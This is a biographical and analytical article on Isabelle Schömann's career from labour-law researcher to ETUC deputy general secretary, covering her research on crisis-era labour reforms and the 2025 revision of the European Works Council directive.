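# Isabelle Schömann: from labour-law researcher to deputy general secretary of the European Trade Union Confederation

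## Who is Isabelle Schömann, and what training did she bring to trade union work?

Isabelle Schömann (born 1967) is a French labour lawyer and one of the two deputy general secretaries of the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC), which represents national union confederations to the institutions of the European Union. The ETUC's congress elected her in Berlin in May 2023, according to her Social Europe author profile, *Isabelle Schömann*. She had spent the previous four years one rank lower in the ETUC's leadership, as a confederal secretary. Her subjects now include labour law, gender equality, workers' participation in company decisions, digitalisation and artificial intelligence, according to the ETUC's staff list.

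Before her first election, Schömann worked for eight years in labour-market research in Berlin, fourteen at the union movement's research institute in Brussels and about three at a scrutiny body within the European Commission. Her 2019 CV, the ETUC's *Isabelle Schömann*, lists no post in a national union, but she belongs to two, IG Metall in Germany and the FGTB in Belgium, according to a 2023 ETUC biography.

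Her career in dates:

- 1986–1989: languages and business studies, with a year in Cardiff
- 1988–1991: traineeships in four legal departments in Cardiff and Paris
- 1989–1994: law at the University of Paris I Panthéon-Sorbonne
- 1994–2002: associate researcher at the Berlin Social Science Center (WZB)
- 2002–2016: European Trade Union Institute (ETUI) in Brussels, as research officer until 2005 and then as senior researcher
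- 2016–2019: principal adviser to the Regulatory Scrutiny Board, the body within the European Commission that checks the quality of impact assessments and major evaluations
- May 2019 to May 2023: confederal secretary of the ETUC
- since May 2023: deputy general secretary of the ETUC

### The ETUC and its leadership

Under its 2023 constitution, the ETUC's members are national union confederations and European trade union federations, which group unions by economic sector; individual workers cannot join. Seventeen national organisations, all affiliates of the International Confederation of Free Trade Unions, founded the ETUC on 8 February 1973, and it later admitted confederations that were not affiliates. It now has 94 national confederations in 42 countries and ten European federations, according to its *Organisation and people*. Together they have about 45 million members, according to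 Eurofound, the EU agency that studies living and working conditions. Eurofound also reports that the EU, the Council of Europe and the European Free Trade Association recognise the ETUC as the only representative union organisation at European level that spans all sectors.

Congress is the ETUC's highest authority and meets every four years. Each national confederation sends delegates according to its size, on a scale that favours smaller confederations: one with 80,000 members has two delegates, and one with a million has seven. The European federations also send delegates, and the women's and youth committees send ten each. A delegation loses its voting rights if it is not balanced between men and women, or if it has four or more delegates and fewer than a quarter of them are aged 35 or under.

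Member organisations put candidates forward, and the general secretary proposes a list for the Secretariat, the elected leadership team. The Executive Committee, which represents the member organisations between congresses, presents that list to congress, where members may still propose changes. Delegates vote by secret ballot, and a candidate needs an absolute majority of the votes cast. A policy resolution needs two thirds to pass if congress has to vote on it.

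The general secretary, currently Esther Lynch, heads the team and speaks for the confederation. The two deputies, Schömann and Claes-Mikael Ståhl, assist her and take over her responsibilities when she is away. The confederal secretaries, currently Tea Jarc, Giulio Romani and Ludovic Voet, rank below the deputies. Deputies and confederal secretaries all run their own policy files, so a confederal secretary who is promoted to deputy still does day-to-day policy work. The president, Wolfgang Katzian of the Austrian union confederation ÖGB, chairs the congress and the committees.

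All mandates end at each congress, and nobody may serve more than two terms "at the same level" unless two thirds of congress agree to an exception. Under that wording, Schömann's term as confederal secretary does not count towards her two-term limit as deputy general secretary.

The leadership carries out policy more than it makes it. The Executive Committee, which meets at least four times a year, decides what positions the ETUC takes towards employers and the EU institutions, by a two-thirds majority if it comes to a vote. A deputy general secretary who presents an ETUC resolution is therefore presenting a text that dozens of national organisations have settled on. The resolution is weaker evidence of her own thinking than an article she has signed, though she may well have contributed to both.

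### Social dialogue and workers' participation

European social dialogue is consultation and negotiation at EU level between unions and employers' organisations, which the EU calls the "social partners". It can end in agreements. Before the ETUC negotiates, its Executive Committee decides who will sit on the delegation and what they may bargain for. At least two thirds of the representatives whose organisations the talks directly concern must support that mandate. The Secretariat supervises the delegation, and the committee hears regular reports. Any draft agreement goes back to the committee, where the same two-thirds rule applies after the organisations concerned have had a chance to consult internally. The federations bargain separately for their own sectors.

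The process is slow, and lawyers get involved in drafting early because a text has to work under dozens of national systems of labour law. Schömann first took part as an ETUI legal adviser, serving on the ETUC's delegations on telework, stress at work, and harassment and violence at work.

Workers' participation covers the right of employees to be informed and consulted about management's decisions in their company and, in some countries, to have members on its board. In a multinational, for example, employees can be informed and consulted across borders through a European works council. According to the ETUC, such a council should exist in any firm with at least 1,000 workers, including at least 150 in each of two member states. A manufacturer with 700 employees in France, 250 in Germany and 150 in Poland meets this test, but one with 5,000 in France and 100 in Germany does not, because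 it has at least 150 workers in only one member state.

If the first of these firms planned to close its German plant and move the work to Poland, its employees would have a right to be informed and consulted about the plan at European level, but they could not veto it. Consultation obliges management to hear an opinion, which is more useful before the decision than after, so union lawyers care a lot about timing and penalties. More than 1,300 of these councils have been set up, and the ETUC describes most of them as active.

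### The research institute

The ETUI, where Schömann spent the longest stretch of her career, is the ETUC's research and training centre. It dates from 1978, according to On Think Tanks' *European Trade Union Institute*, and took its present form in 2005 through a merger with the European Trade Union College and the Trade Union Technical Bureau. On its website about worker participation, the ETUI describes its task as doing research and giving scientific, educational and technical support to the ETUC and its affiliates. In February 2026, for example, the ETUI (2026) invited affiliates to send people to Brussels for a five-day course that trains union trainers.

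The institute is a non-profit organisation under Belgian law with about 70 staff, according to *What is the European Trade Union Institute (ETUI)?*, a summary by the Polish union Solidarność. An advisory commission of 22 members, most of them scientists, supports its medium-term strategy. The European Union helps to fund the institute.

Eurofound calls the ETUI an independent centre with its own administrative bodies. On Think Tanks describes its research as intellectually independent and its topics as those of strategic importance for trade unions. Together, these descriptions suggest that the institute is more independent in its findings than in its choice of topics. Its researchers may reach conclusions that unions dislike, but they work on questions that unions need answered, and partly with EU money. Both facts are relevant to Schömann's publications from those years.

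### Languages, companies and law

Schömann took her baccalauréat, the French school-leaving examination, in 1986 in literature, philosophy and languages (French, English and German). She spent a year at Rumney College of Technology in Cardiff, then studied from 1987 to 1989 for a *brevet de technicien supérieur*, a two-year vocational diploma, in management assistance, again in the three languages. As she began her law degree, she also took courses in business English and business German at the French-British and French-German chambers of commerce. According to her ETUC CV, she is fluent in English and German.

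Between 1988 and 1991 she also did traineeships in the legal departments of Aeroquip in Cardiff and, in Paris, of the public broadcaster Antenne 2, the bank Crédit Lyonnais and the engineering company Technip. There she saw law from the employer's side before she specialised in employment law. Her first degree, which she completed at Paris I in 1992, was in commercial and competition law.

She turned to social and labour law with her master's degree in 1992–93 and stayed in that field for the DEA, a French postgraduate diploma, in 1993–94. Her CV lists no doctorate or admission to the bar, so "labour lawyer" in her case means a legal researcher and adviser. She also kept up her earlier subject. Her ETUI staff page, *Isabelle Schömann*, lists further training in European competition law in 2003, when she was already in Brussels. This was useful for a union lawyer because the economic freedoms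 that EU law gives companies can conflict with workers' right to take collective action, a problem she went on to study at the institute.

For the DEA she wrote a thesis on the right to work, comparing the legal guarantee of that right in France and Germany with its implementation. In European constitutional debate, the phrase means a person's claim to have the chance of a job, unlike in American "right-to-work" laws, which restrict agreements that make workers pay union fees. The two countries make a useful comparison because the preamble to the French constitution of 1946 declares a right to obtain employment, while the German Basic Law of 1949 protects the free choice of an occupation but doesn't promise anyone a job. In much of her later research, she similarly examined what member states had actually done with EU directives.

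### Berlin, 1994–2002

She moved from Paris to the WZB, a social science research institute in Berlin, where she joined Günther Schmid's research unit on labour market policy and employment. The CV and the ETUI staff page both date this period 1994 to 2002. The 2023 biography gives "1995 to 2022", which cannot be right because she joined the ETUC's leadership in 2019.

Her first field there was the legal and political guarantee of the right to work, which extended her thesis to Europe as a whole. Another was non-standard employment in the EU, which covers fixed-term, part-time, agency and other work outside the permanent full-time contract. Such work fits awkwardly into labour law because many protections assume a stable employer and long service. A worker on a string of six-month contracts may have the same rights on paper as a permanent colleague but never serve long enough to use them.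 She returned to the subject at the ETUI, and the ETUI reports on her publication list include a legal analysis of how member states had implemented the directive on fixed-term work.

In 2000 she published a 48-page WZB paper, *Moving towards employment insurance*, with Klaus Schömann, Stefanie Flechtner and Ralf Mytzek. It dealt with unemployment insurance and employment protection in the countries of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich economies. Both respond to the risk of losing a job. Employment protection, chiefly the rules on dismissal, makes it harder or more expensive for an employer to end the job, while unemployment insurance replaces part of the wage once the job has gone. A country can have generous unemployment insurance and weak employment protection, or the reverse, so a lawyer who reads only the dismissal rules can misjudge how secure its workers are.

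Her last topic in Berlin was the early recognition of skill needs, together with worker participation. A company or public agency that can tell some years ahead which qualifications will be in demand can retrain people while they still have jobs, rather than resort to redundancies and outside hiring, the usual remedies when it finds out late. In 2002 she wrote a 273-page WZB report on the subject with Sophie Rouault and Heidi Oschmiansky, and they used the subtitle to ask whether implementation could become cooperative. The same year she moved to Brussels, where the ETUI had hired her as a labour lawyer to coordinate NETLEX, the ETUC's network of trade union lawyers.

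## What did she research at the ETUI between 2002 and 2016?

As coordinator of NETLEX, Schömann could put the same legal question to trade union lawyers across Europe and compare their answers, which suited her research. She also coordinated the institute's research group on Transnational Trade Union Rights. According to her ETUI staff page, the group's subjects included a social constitution for Europe and workers' rights to information and consultation.

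She gave legal advice on the ETUC negotiations that led to European agreements on telework in 2002, stress at work in 2004, and harassment and violence at work in 2007. None of these became a directive. National unions and employers' organisations undertook to carry them out themselves, following their own country's usual practice, so a vague clause would have let a reluctant employers' federation do very little.

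### Company democracy

In 1997 Renault announced the closure of its plant at Vilvoorde, in Belgium, without first consulting the workforce. At the time, EU law required consultation only in particular situations, such as collective redundancies. Directive 2002/14/EC introduced the first general duty to inform and consult employees. It covers either undertakings with at least 50 employees or establishments with at least 20, as each member state chooses. Governments had until 23 March 2005 to write it into national law.

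According to worker-participation.eu, an ETUI website, NETLEX drew up a questionnaire for ETUC affiliates on what their governments had done. The ETUI based a comparative report, *Information and consultation in the European Community* (2006), on the replies. Its main finding was that many member states had opted for a minimal interpretation, which left the right to information and consultation "fragile". Schömann (2006) also wrote about the subject in *A hard climb towards company democracy in Europe*, a three-page article in the institute's journal, *Transfer*. The report's summary also uses the image of a climb to describe the slow advance of democracy inside companies.

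Union lawyers are well placed to notice when a government has done as little as it can. But a directive of this kind sets a minimum, and a state that meets it has complied, so calling this "minimal" is partly a political complaint. The report could more easily show that governments had been unambitious than that they had broken the law.

Two years later she approached the subject from the company's side. In *Corporate governance, workers' participation and CSR* (corporate social responsibility), Kluge and Schömann (2008) argued that, after a decade in which only shareholders' profits seemed to count, more multinationals had realised they would lose legitimacy unless they behaved responsibly. Norbert Kluge was also a senior researcher at the institute. The two linked this new demand for responsible behaviour to older forms of worker representation, such as works councils, and to the social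 responsibility agreements that unions were beginning to negotiate at global level. In their view, a "good company" routinely deals with its workers' representatives and does not substitute a glossy report on its values for doing so.

### Codes and agreements in multinationals

In *Codes of conduct and international framework agreements* (2008), a study for the EU agency Eurofound, Schömann, André Sobczak, Eckhard Voss and Peter Wilke compared two instruments that multinationals can use for their plants outside Europe, where European participation rights don't apply. Management can write and change a code of conduct alone, but it signs an international framework agreement with a global union federation.

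In 2002 Bosch introduced a "Code of Values", with seven core values meant to guide staff through a period of cultural change. It also had "Basic principles of social responsibility", which management, employee representatives and the International Metalworkers' Federation all signed, according to Eurofound's case study. PSA Peugeot Citroën went further by involving national unions. Its chief executive signed an agreement with the international and European metalworkers' federations on 1 March 2006, and 33 national unions from the ten countries where the group had more than 500 workers then signed it too, Eurofound reports. A local union that has signed such a text can cite it to the plant manager.

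Schömann, Sobczak and colleagues (2008) discussed the results in *International framework agreements*, an article that explained why both sides sign. National labour law does not apply across borders and international labour law is weak, so a negotiated text fills part of the gap. They also stressed the limits of private self-regulation and discussed the controversial question of whether labour standards need supranational structures. The study rests partly on interviews inside companies that had chosen to sign, which are good evidence of how the agreements work there but provide little evidence about firms that refuse to negotiate.

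### Fundamental rights

Fundamental rights could give unions stronger protection than an agreement signed by a company, provided that judges applied them. The EU proclaimed its Charter of Fundamental Rights in 2000, with rights to consultation, collective bargaining and protection against unjustified dismissal, but it was not binding until the Lisbon Treaty took effect in December 2009. Before then, the Charter could still gain authority if judges kept citing it. During this period, Schömann and her ETUI colleague Stefan Clauwaert examined how the EU courts were using it, in a chapter whose title included the phrase "towards recognition of the constitutional value of the EU Charter". In 2006, they returned to its legal effects in a longer chapter with Brian Bercusson, a leading scholar of European labour law.

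She also turned to the European Convention on Human Rights, a separate treaty with its own court in Strasbourg. In 2013 she, Filip Dorssemont and Klaus Lörcher published a book on the Convention and the employment relation, which worker-participation.eu lists among the ETUI's publications. The Convention protects freedom of association, although it contains no right to a job or to fair pay. In *Demir and Baykara v. Turkey* (2008), the Strasbourg court treated collective bargaining as an essential element of that freedom. The EU's Court of Justice had ruled in 2007, in the *Viking* and *Laval* cases, that industrial action could unlawfully restrict companies' economic freedoms, so union lawyers had good reason to take an interest in the Strasbourg court.

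### The 2012 map of labour law reforms

The financial crisis put these rights under pressure in many countries at once. Clauwaert and Schömann (2012), in *The crisis and national labour law reforms*, recorded changes in labour law from the start of 2010 to 22 February 2012. Their table covers 24 of the 27 states then in the EU, omitting Austria, Denmark and Malta, although a footnote lists only 21. They drew on information from ETUC affiliates, on the loan agreements of Greece, Ireland and Portugal, and on Eurofound's online reports, newsletters and academic articles. They left out minimum wages, social security and cuts in public services.

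The table groups the changes into four areas of law. The totals come from *Dismantling labour law in member states* (2012), Agence Europe's press report on the study, and the examples come from the paper itself.

| Area of law | States with changes, out of 24 | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Atypical contracts | 21 | Czech Republic: fixed-term contracts of three years instead of two, renewable twice, so up to nine years with one employer |
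| Working time | 15 | Hungary: annual overtime limit up from 200 hours to 250, or 300 by collective agreement |
| Dismissal | 14 | Spain: a weaker duty to inform and consult workers' representatives |
| Collective bargaining | 14 | Romania: sectoral agreements in place of the annual national one |

Greece, for example, introduced a contract for people up to the age of 25, with a two-year trial period and pay 20 per cent below the previous rate for a first job. The employer paid no social contributions, and the worker could not claim unemployment benefit when the contract ended. In Portugal, a bill of early 2012 halved overtime supplements, from 50 to 25 per cent for the first hour and from 75 to 37.5 per cent for further hours. Someone on €10 an hour who worked two hours of overtime would earn €26.25 for them instead of €32.50.

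Clauwaert and Schömann found a fifth trend even more worrying, which was how governments introduced the reforms. They wrote that governments in Estonia, Hungary and Slovakia had used emergency procedures to bypass the unions and employers, and that those in Greece and Italy had bypassed parliament.

On the first page they describe the reforms as either "triggered by the crisis" or introduced using the crisis "falsely" as an excuse. In support of the second description, they say that there was no evidence that labour law had caused the crisis, that some governments had begun their reforms before it, and that other reforms had no link to it. In Hungary, a political shift to the right had sped up the reforms. In 2013, they and Carole Lang made the same criticism of most of the working-time reforms they had studied, according to worker-participation.eu.

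### What the 2014 papers added

In *Labour law reforms in Europe*, Schömann (2014) narrowed the subject to dismissal and extended the period to February 2014. She examined the law on each stage of dismissal, from notice and severance pay to reinstatement and access to the courts. After February 2012, for instance, Spain no longer required a public authority to approve collective redundancies, and judges responded by checking more closely whether the employer had really consulted. Estonia had already limited the employer's share of redundancy pay to one month's wages and moved the rest to the unemployment insurance fund.

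Across these cases she saw the purpose of the law shift from protecting jobs to compensating workers for losing them, while governments were also reducing the compensation. The obstacles to going to court alarmed her most. One of her examples was the employment tribunal fees that Britain introduced in 2013, which the UK Supreme Court ruled unlawful four years later.

She also traced how pressure from Brussels reached national law. Since 2011 the Commission had proposed yearly recommendations to each member state. Six concerned dismissal law in the first round, eight in the second and four in the third. The number may have fallen because governments had by then done as the Commission asked. Countries that needed loans had less choice, because the "Troika" of the Commission, the European Central Bank and the International Monetary Fund made labour law reforms a condition of the loans.

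Her other paper of February 2014, the brief *Collective labour law under attack* (ETUI 2014), presented the results of two seminars by the Transnational Trade Union Rights group. The group had already issued a manifesto on social rights in the crisis, backed by more than 590 lawyers. In the brief, Schömann considered where unions could bring a case. She thought the most suitable routes were the Council of Europe's collective complaints procedure, where the state had accepted it, and the freedom of association committee of the International Labour Organization (ILO). The European Court of Human Rights was harder to reach, since a union must first exhaust the national courts and then show that it is a "victim", which is difficult with a general austerity law. A direct action against decisions of the Council of the EU stood little chance at the EU's Court of Justice, so a national court would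 have to refer the question.

The first two routes had already been tested in Greece. Schömann (2014) set out the rulings in her June lecture slides, *National labour law reforms in time of crisis*. The European Committee of Social Rights held unanimously that Greece had violated the European Social Charter by allowing dismissal without notice or compensation during probation in a permanent job. The May 2010 loan agreement had required Greece to extend that probation to one year. The ILO committee acknowledged that the situation was grave and exceptional but found "repeated and extensive interventions" in collective bargaining. Greece accepted the Social Charter ruling and called the measures provisional, but gave no date for ending them. So the route Schömann recommended could lead to a clear legal victory without changing the dismissed worker's situation.

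### Was the crisis a false excuse?

The COE's *Labour markets reforms in Europe*, a survey by a French advisory council on employment, supports the ETUI's account of the reforms. It used data from the Commission and the ILO and found the same general direction, with looser rules on employment contracts, especially permanent ones, and more bargaining at company level. The ETUI is a union institute and got part of its information from unions, but this therefore matters less for the list of laws itself than for the choice of what to list and the adjectives used.

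The totals are harder to interpret because the table marks changes "announced and/or adopted", whatever their size or direction. The "21 out of 24" states that changed their rules on atypical contracts include some whose new rules on temporary agency work gave workers more protection, as the paper acknowledges. Some of the working-time measures were short-time schemes that kept people in their jobs.

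The accusation that governments used the crisis as an excuse can mean two things. If it means that some governments already wanted these reforms and used the crisis to push them through, the cases that began before 2008 support it. But Clauwaert and Schömann conclude that it is difficult to tell whether the reforms responded to the crisis or merely accompanied it, with "no certainty about any causal link". That is much weaker than the word "falsely" on their first page, and in her 2014 lecture Schömann put the point as a question. If the accusation means that the reforms could not help because labour law had not caused the crisis, it doesn't follow, because a recession that starts in the banks may still last longer where employers are afraid to hire.

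In its 2007 communication on "flexicurity", meaning flexible contracts combined with security for the worker, the Commission drew on OECD research to argue that strict rules reduce dismissals but also make it harder for unemployed people to find work. Its reasoning was roughly that employers who fear the cost of dismissing someone prefer to offer temporary contracts, so older permanent staff are well protected while young people and many women go from one short contract to the next. During the crisis the Commission added that rigid rules keep workers from moving out of shrinking industries into growing ones. It proposed loosening the standard contract and relying more on unemployment benefits and help with finding work.

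Schömann first objected to how the strictness of employment protection was measured. The OECD's index measures the expense and procedure that a dismissal involves for the employer, and the OECD itself admitted that it might not capture how well the law protects workers. Next she cited ILO research that found a small positive association between stricter protection and employment, and a French study that found no overall link between protection and the level of unemployment. She also pointed to short-time work early in the crisis as proof that existing labour law could be flexible. Finally, she argued, with Bercusson, that labour law exists to offset the inequality between employer and worker, and that the Commission had recast it as a conflict between workers with secure jobs and workers without them.

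The research on unemployment weakens the Commission's case less than it seems to, because the Commission had already conceded that the effect on total unemployment was limited. Its argument was about who gets the jobs. Schömann replied that the reforms had pushed young, female and older workers into unemployment and brought them back on worse terms, but mapping legal changes cannot show this. Greece and Spain reformed heavily while their economies were collapsing, and unemployment there would have risen under any dismissal law. One of her own cases, Slovenia, also fits what the Commission recommended rather well. Its 2013 reform made permanent staff easier to dismiss and tightened the rules on fixed-term contracts and agency work.

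Later research comes closer to testing the effects, and it mostly supports her. Heyes and Lewis (2015) concluded in an academic journal article, *Relied upon for the heavy lifting*, that deregulation was reducing workers' security without stimulating recovery. The ETUI's own book *Myths of employment deregulation* examined nine member states and found that deregulation had no significant influence on employment levels, while insecure work increased, as Social Europe reported in 2017. For example, it compares Slovakia, which made 14 reforms between 2008 and 2014, with Poland, which made one. However, this is again a union institute's work, and a few years of recession are a short time to judge rules meant to change how firms hire. The promised jobs had not appeared by then, which is a reason to doubt the Commission's remedy but does not show what governments intended.

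Her legal objection is stronger because it doesn't depend on employment figures. A reform can violate a treaty the state has ratified even if it creates jobs, and in the Greek cases the responsible committees had found violations.

### REFIT and the Pillar of Social Rights

In the 2014 paper on dismissal, Schömann had traced the loosening of labour law to the Commission's "better regulation" agenda of the early 2000s. The latest part of that agenda was REFIT, the programme for reviewing and simplifying existing EU law. In May 2015 she wrote an ETUI brief about it, *EU REFIT machinery ‘cutting red tape’ at the cost of the acquis* (2015). The *acquis* is the body of EU law already in force. She argued that better regulation had become political, with a rhetoric that presented any legislation as an obstacle to growth and jobs and a particular burden on small firms. She considered the evaluations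 expensive, slow, of doubtful quality and mostly one-sided, and argued that REFIT had become a threat to EU social law.

The European Commission (2015) rejected that reading in the same month. It wrote that better regulation was not about "deregulating or deprioritising certain policy areas", and it named social protection and fundamental rights among the values it would not compromise. The programme's stated aim of finding out whether a law still works is hard to oppose, and an evaluation can also show that a law needs strengthening. But a law's costs are easier to count than its benefits. An employer can add up the hours and lawyers' fees that a consultation procedure requires, while nobody can reliably estimate the benefit of a plant staying open because management had to consult its workers. As a result, even an evaluator with no wish to deregulate can judge the rule unfavourably.

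The European Economic and Social Committee, an EU advisory body that includes both employers and unions, shared part of her concern. In *The REFIT programme*, it asked that reviews not decide in advance whether to extend or repeal a law. It also refused to take part in any effort to reduce the quantity of EU law that did not first measure the consequences. Schömann soon dealt with such evaluations herself at the Regulatory Scrutiny Board.

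By then the Commission was also preparing a European Pillar of Social Rights, a list of principles on access to work, working conditions and social protection, and in March 2016 it opened a consultation on a first outline. Schömann and Lörcher responded with an ETUI report, *The European pillar of social rights: critical legal analysis and proposals*, which European Sources Online dates to 2016. Workers cannot rely on a declaration of social principles in court until a legislator or a judge connects it to binding law, a problem she had met in 2002 with the Charter. The outline left that connection largely to later legislation.

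## How did she reach the ETUC leadership, and which files has she held?

In 2016 Schömann left the ETUI to become principal adviser to the Regulatory Scrutiny Board, the Commission's internal quality-control body. A year earlier she had called REFIT a threat to EU social law. Also in 2016, according to her ETUC CV, she advised the workers' group of the European Economic and Social Committee on the Pillar of Social Rights.

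The Board checks impact assessments and major evaluations. A Commission department writes an impact assessment before it proposes a law, to set out the problem, compare the options and estimate their effects. An evaluation examines how an existing law has worked. The Board gives an opinion on the draft, which informs the decision of the College of Commissioners, the Commission's political leadership. If the opinion is negative, the department normally has to revise the draft and resubmit it.

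The Board judges the evidence for a policy and leaves the choice of policy to the commissioners, but the two are hard to separate. If a department wants companies to consult their workers earlier, for example, the Board may ask how many companies already do so, what the extra meetings would cost and why national law can't solve the problem. A department without good answers loses time and may drop part of the plan.

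In May 2018 the Commission published an evaluation of the European Works Council Directive that later helped the unions. Among other problems, it found ineffective consultation, poor access to the courts and penalties that often failed to deter. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2025/2450 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) cites these findings as reasons for stricter rules. Whether or not Schömann was involved in the evaluation, the Commission's review process led in this case to more protection for workers, the opposite of what she had feared from REFIT.

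### Vienna 2019, Berlin 2023

The ETUC's congress in Vienna elected her in May 2019 as one of three confederal secretaries, with Liina Carr and Ludovic Voet. The congress re-elected Luca Visentini as general secretary, chose Esther Lynch and Per Hilmersson as his deputies and made Laurent Berger, of the French confederation CFDT, president. The Lithuanian confederation LPSK carried the announcement, *Luca Visentini re-elected General Secretary, Laurent Berger elected ETUC President*. The congress also adopted a programme for 2019–23 that called for stronger EU law on informing and consulting workers, worker representation on company boards and European works councils, all of which became Schömann's responsibility.

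Two of the three top posts changed hands before the next congress. Claes-Mikael Ståhl became a deputy general secretary in September 2021, according to Social Europe's *Claes-Mikael Ståhl*, and Lynch became general secretary in December 2022, according to the ETUC's *Esther Lynch* (2023). About 600 delegates met for the congress in Berlin from 23 to 26 May 2023. The ETUC's list of candidates for the Secretariat had the same six names as today's team, with Schömann and Ståhl for the two deputy posts. The list had one candidate per post, so the member organisations had probably settled the choice before the delegates voted. All six were elected, and the ETUC described them as the youngest leadership team in its history.

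Schömann was elected confederal secretary in Vienna and deputy general secretary in Berlin in 2023. Some descriptions of her career call the 2023 vote a re-election, which is wrong if it means re-election to the same post. Of the three confederal secretaries chosen in Vienna, only Voet returned to the same job in Berlin.

Her current term runs until the next congress, due in 2027, when she could stand for a second term as deputy. The ETUC called her deputy general secretary in a press release of 27 October 2025 and does the same on its undated staff list.

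### How her files changed

Three ETUC documents give the clearest record of her responsibilities: the 2019 CV, the May 2023 biography and the staff list from after the Berlin congress.

| Subject | 2019 | May 2023 | Staff list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers' participation | Schömann | Schömann | Schömann |
| Single market and competition | Schömann | Schömann | Schömann |
| Digitalisation | Schömann | Schömann, with a focus on AI | Schömann, with AI as a separate topic |
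| Gender equality | not on her list | Schömann | Schömann |
| ETUCLEX (litigation) | not on her list | Schömann | Schömann |
| Industrial policy | Schömann | Schömann | Voet |
| Standardisation | Schömann | not on her list | Ståhl |
| Public services | Schömann | not on her list | Romani |

The May 2023 biography describes her work as a confederal secretary standing for deputy general secretary. She was therefore already responsible for gender equality and AI before her promotion, and she kept both files afterwards. Industrial policy was the only large file she held in May 2023 and later passed to a colleague.

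The staff list has 35 topics under her name, far more than either earlier document, mostly because it divides the same work more finely. For example, workers' participation also appears as information and consultation, European works councils and board-level representation. She also deals with the ETUC's committees on fundamental rights and internal market legislation, on workers' participation and company policy, and on women.

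REFIT is one of the 35 topics. She criticised the programme as a researcher, then worked at the Board, and now handles it for the unions. Her view of the wider agenda does not seem to have softened. In an article for Social Europe she attacked the Commission's "one in, one out" approach, under which it offsets the burdens of new laws by removing existing ones. She argued that it stigmatised democratic regulation, according to the summary on her Social Europe author profile.

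### The campaign on European works councils

Outside AI, her file on European works councils produced the most tangible result. She had sat on the ETUI's own works council, so she knew such bodies from the employee's side. By the time of the campaign, European works councils and similar bodies in European companies had led to only 93 court cases, according to *Shaping the Future of Work by Empowering EWCs*, an ETUC brochure with a foreword signed by Schömann. The Commission's evaluation suggests that many councils had trouble getting to court and little to gain there, so the low number doesn't necessarily mean that most companies obeyed the law.

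The European Parliament asked for a revision in February 2023, and the Commission proposed one in January 2024. That May, several European trade union organisations urged national governments not to be "blinded" by employers' "false arguments", Agence Europe reported in *European trade unions call on EU Council not to give in*. Schömann made her own case later that month in *For the sake of Europe* (2024), an article for The Progressive Post. She wrote that national systems of industrial relations were reaching their limits because companies had become mainly European or international.

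Negotiators from Parliament and the Council reached a deal on 20 May 2025. Parliament approved it on 9 October by 414 votes to 139, with 61 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament approves agreement reached with EU Council on updated rules* (2025). The Council approved it on 27 October. In the ETUC's *Trade unions win stronger voice in multinational companies*, Schömann called the outcome "a landmark moment for workers' rights in Europe". The confederation wrote that the outcome matched its ten demands, although the unions got less than they had asked for on several of them.

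| The ETUC's demand | The final directive |
|---|---|
| Suspend company decisions until management has consulted properly | No such rule; member states must provide dissuasive financial penalties |
| Make management pay for legal action | Management pays reasonable court costs, or the state provides an equivalent such as legal aid or insurance |
| Treat any issue with potential effects on the European workforce as transnational | Workers in at least two countries must be likely to feel the effects |
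| Limit secrecy | Management must give its reasons and, where possible, a time limit |
| Count franchises as part of the group | They count only if one company has a dominant influence over the other |
| End the exemption for old voluntary agreements | Employees can request a new council, with default rules if talks fail for two years |

The new definition of "transnational" closes a gap. If a group planned to shut a gearbox factory in Spain that supplies its assembly plant in Slovakia, management could previously argue that the closure was a Spanish matter. Under the revised rules, the works council has a say if the closure can reasonably be expected to affect the Slovak workers too, for instance by changing their supply chain.

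Management must then give the council enough information, early enough, to assess the plan in depth. The council has a reasonable time to give its opinion, depending on the urgency. If it gives one, management must reply in writing, with reasons, before making the decision, though management can still close the factory whatever the council says.

Suspension was the ETUC's top demand, and its absence is the biggest gap in the result. If the Spanish factory closes without consultation, a court may later fine the company, but the jobs will already be gone. Penalties must reflect how serious and deliberate the breach was, and must either take the company's turnover into account or deter breaches to a similar degree. That could make breaking the rules expensive for a large group, depending on the amounts that national parliaments choose.

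The main employers' confederations of Germany, France and Sweden (BDA, MEDEF and Svenskt Näringsliv) had fought hard against court-ordered suspensions. In their letter of 30 April 2025, *Revision of the European Works Council Directive*, they warned that these would delay critical decisions and bring works councils closer to codetermination, or sharing in the decision itself. They had a point, since anyone who can hold up a closure can bargain over it. But a suspension that ends once management has consulted is not a veto, and a company could avoid it by consulting on time.

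In the same letter, the employers asked for the word "substantially" to return to the definition of transnational matters, so that small effects would not trigger a consultation. They did not get the word into the article, but they got the idea into the preamble, which limits the concept to measures that could affect employees in a substantial and not merely trivial way. I expect the first disputes to be about that wording, though a preamble guides judges without binding them as an article does.

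Some summaries by the unions' allies overstate the directive. Member states may choose a way to fund court cases other than making companies cover the legal costs, and the rule that works councils meet management twice a year is a default that applies only when the parties have no agreement of their own. AK Europa, the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, wrote that companies will always have to cover legal costs and that the councils must meet management at least twice a year. It is right, though, that a member state may go further and let its courts suspend a decision.

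The campaign has now moved to national governments, which have until 1 January 2028 to change their laws and must apply most of the new rules from 2 January 2029. The ETUC was quick to press them, but the content of the laws matters more than speed, because a government could meet the deadline with low fines and no suspension. Many governments similarly did the minimum with the 2002 directive that Schömann studied at the ETUI.

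### The employers' objection and her answer

Six days before Parliament voted, BusinessEurope, the main European employers' organisation, asked its members to reject the deal. BusinessEurope's director general, Markus Beyrer, argued in *Revision of the European Works Councils Directive* (2025) that the new definition would blur the line between European and national consultation, and that companies would have to pay the councils' legal costs and would find it harder to protect market-sensitive information. He considered the existing directive a strong framework and said the revision contradicted the EU's promise to simplify its laws.

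Schömann answered that participation also benefits companies. In the ETUC's *Democracy at work* (2025), she called the result of the vote good news for workers and "for all economic actors in the internal market". She had written in her foreword to the works council brochure that companies with robust participation are more innovative, productive and equitable. The ETUC added that the revision brought no new costs for businesses that comply with the law.

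The ETUC's claim about costs is too strong. A company under the default rules will have to pay for a second in-person meeting each year, even if it has never broken the law. It must also pay the reasonable costs of the council's legal experts, though both sums are small for a multinational.

Her own argument about productivity is harder to assess. Well-run companies may find it easier to involve their workers, so participation could accompany good results without causing them. Even if participation does improve results, employers can ask why the law has to impose something profitable. A better argument for the law is that consultation partly benefits people whom management has no commercial reason to consider, such as the workers in a factory it is about to close.

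BusinessEurope overstated its case too. Management may still share information in confidence, or withhold it altogether if disclosure would seriously harm the company, but it must now explain why. The three national confederations had also feared that members of a European council could pass secrets on to national representatives, but the final text keeps the duty of confidentiality. The 2018 evaluation also makes it difficult to call the old framework strong, at least on enforcement.

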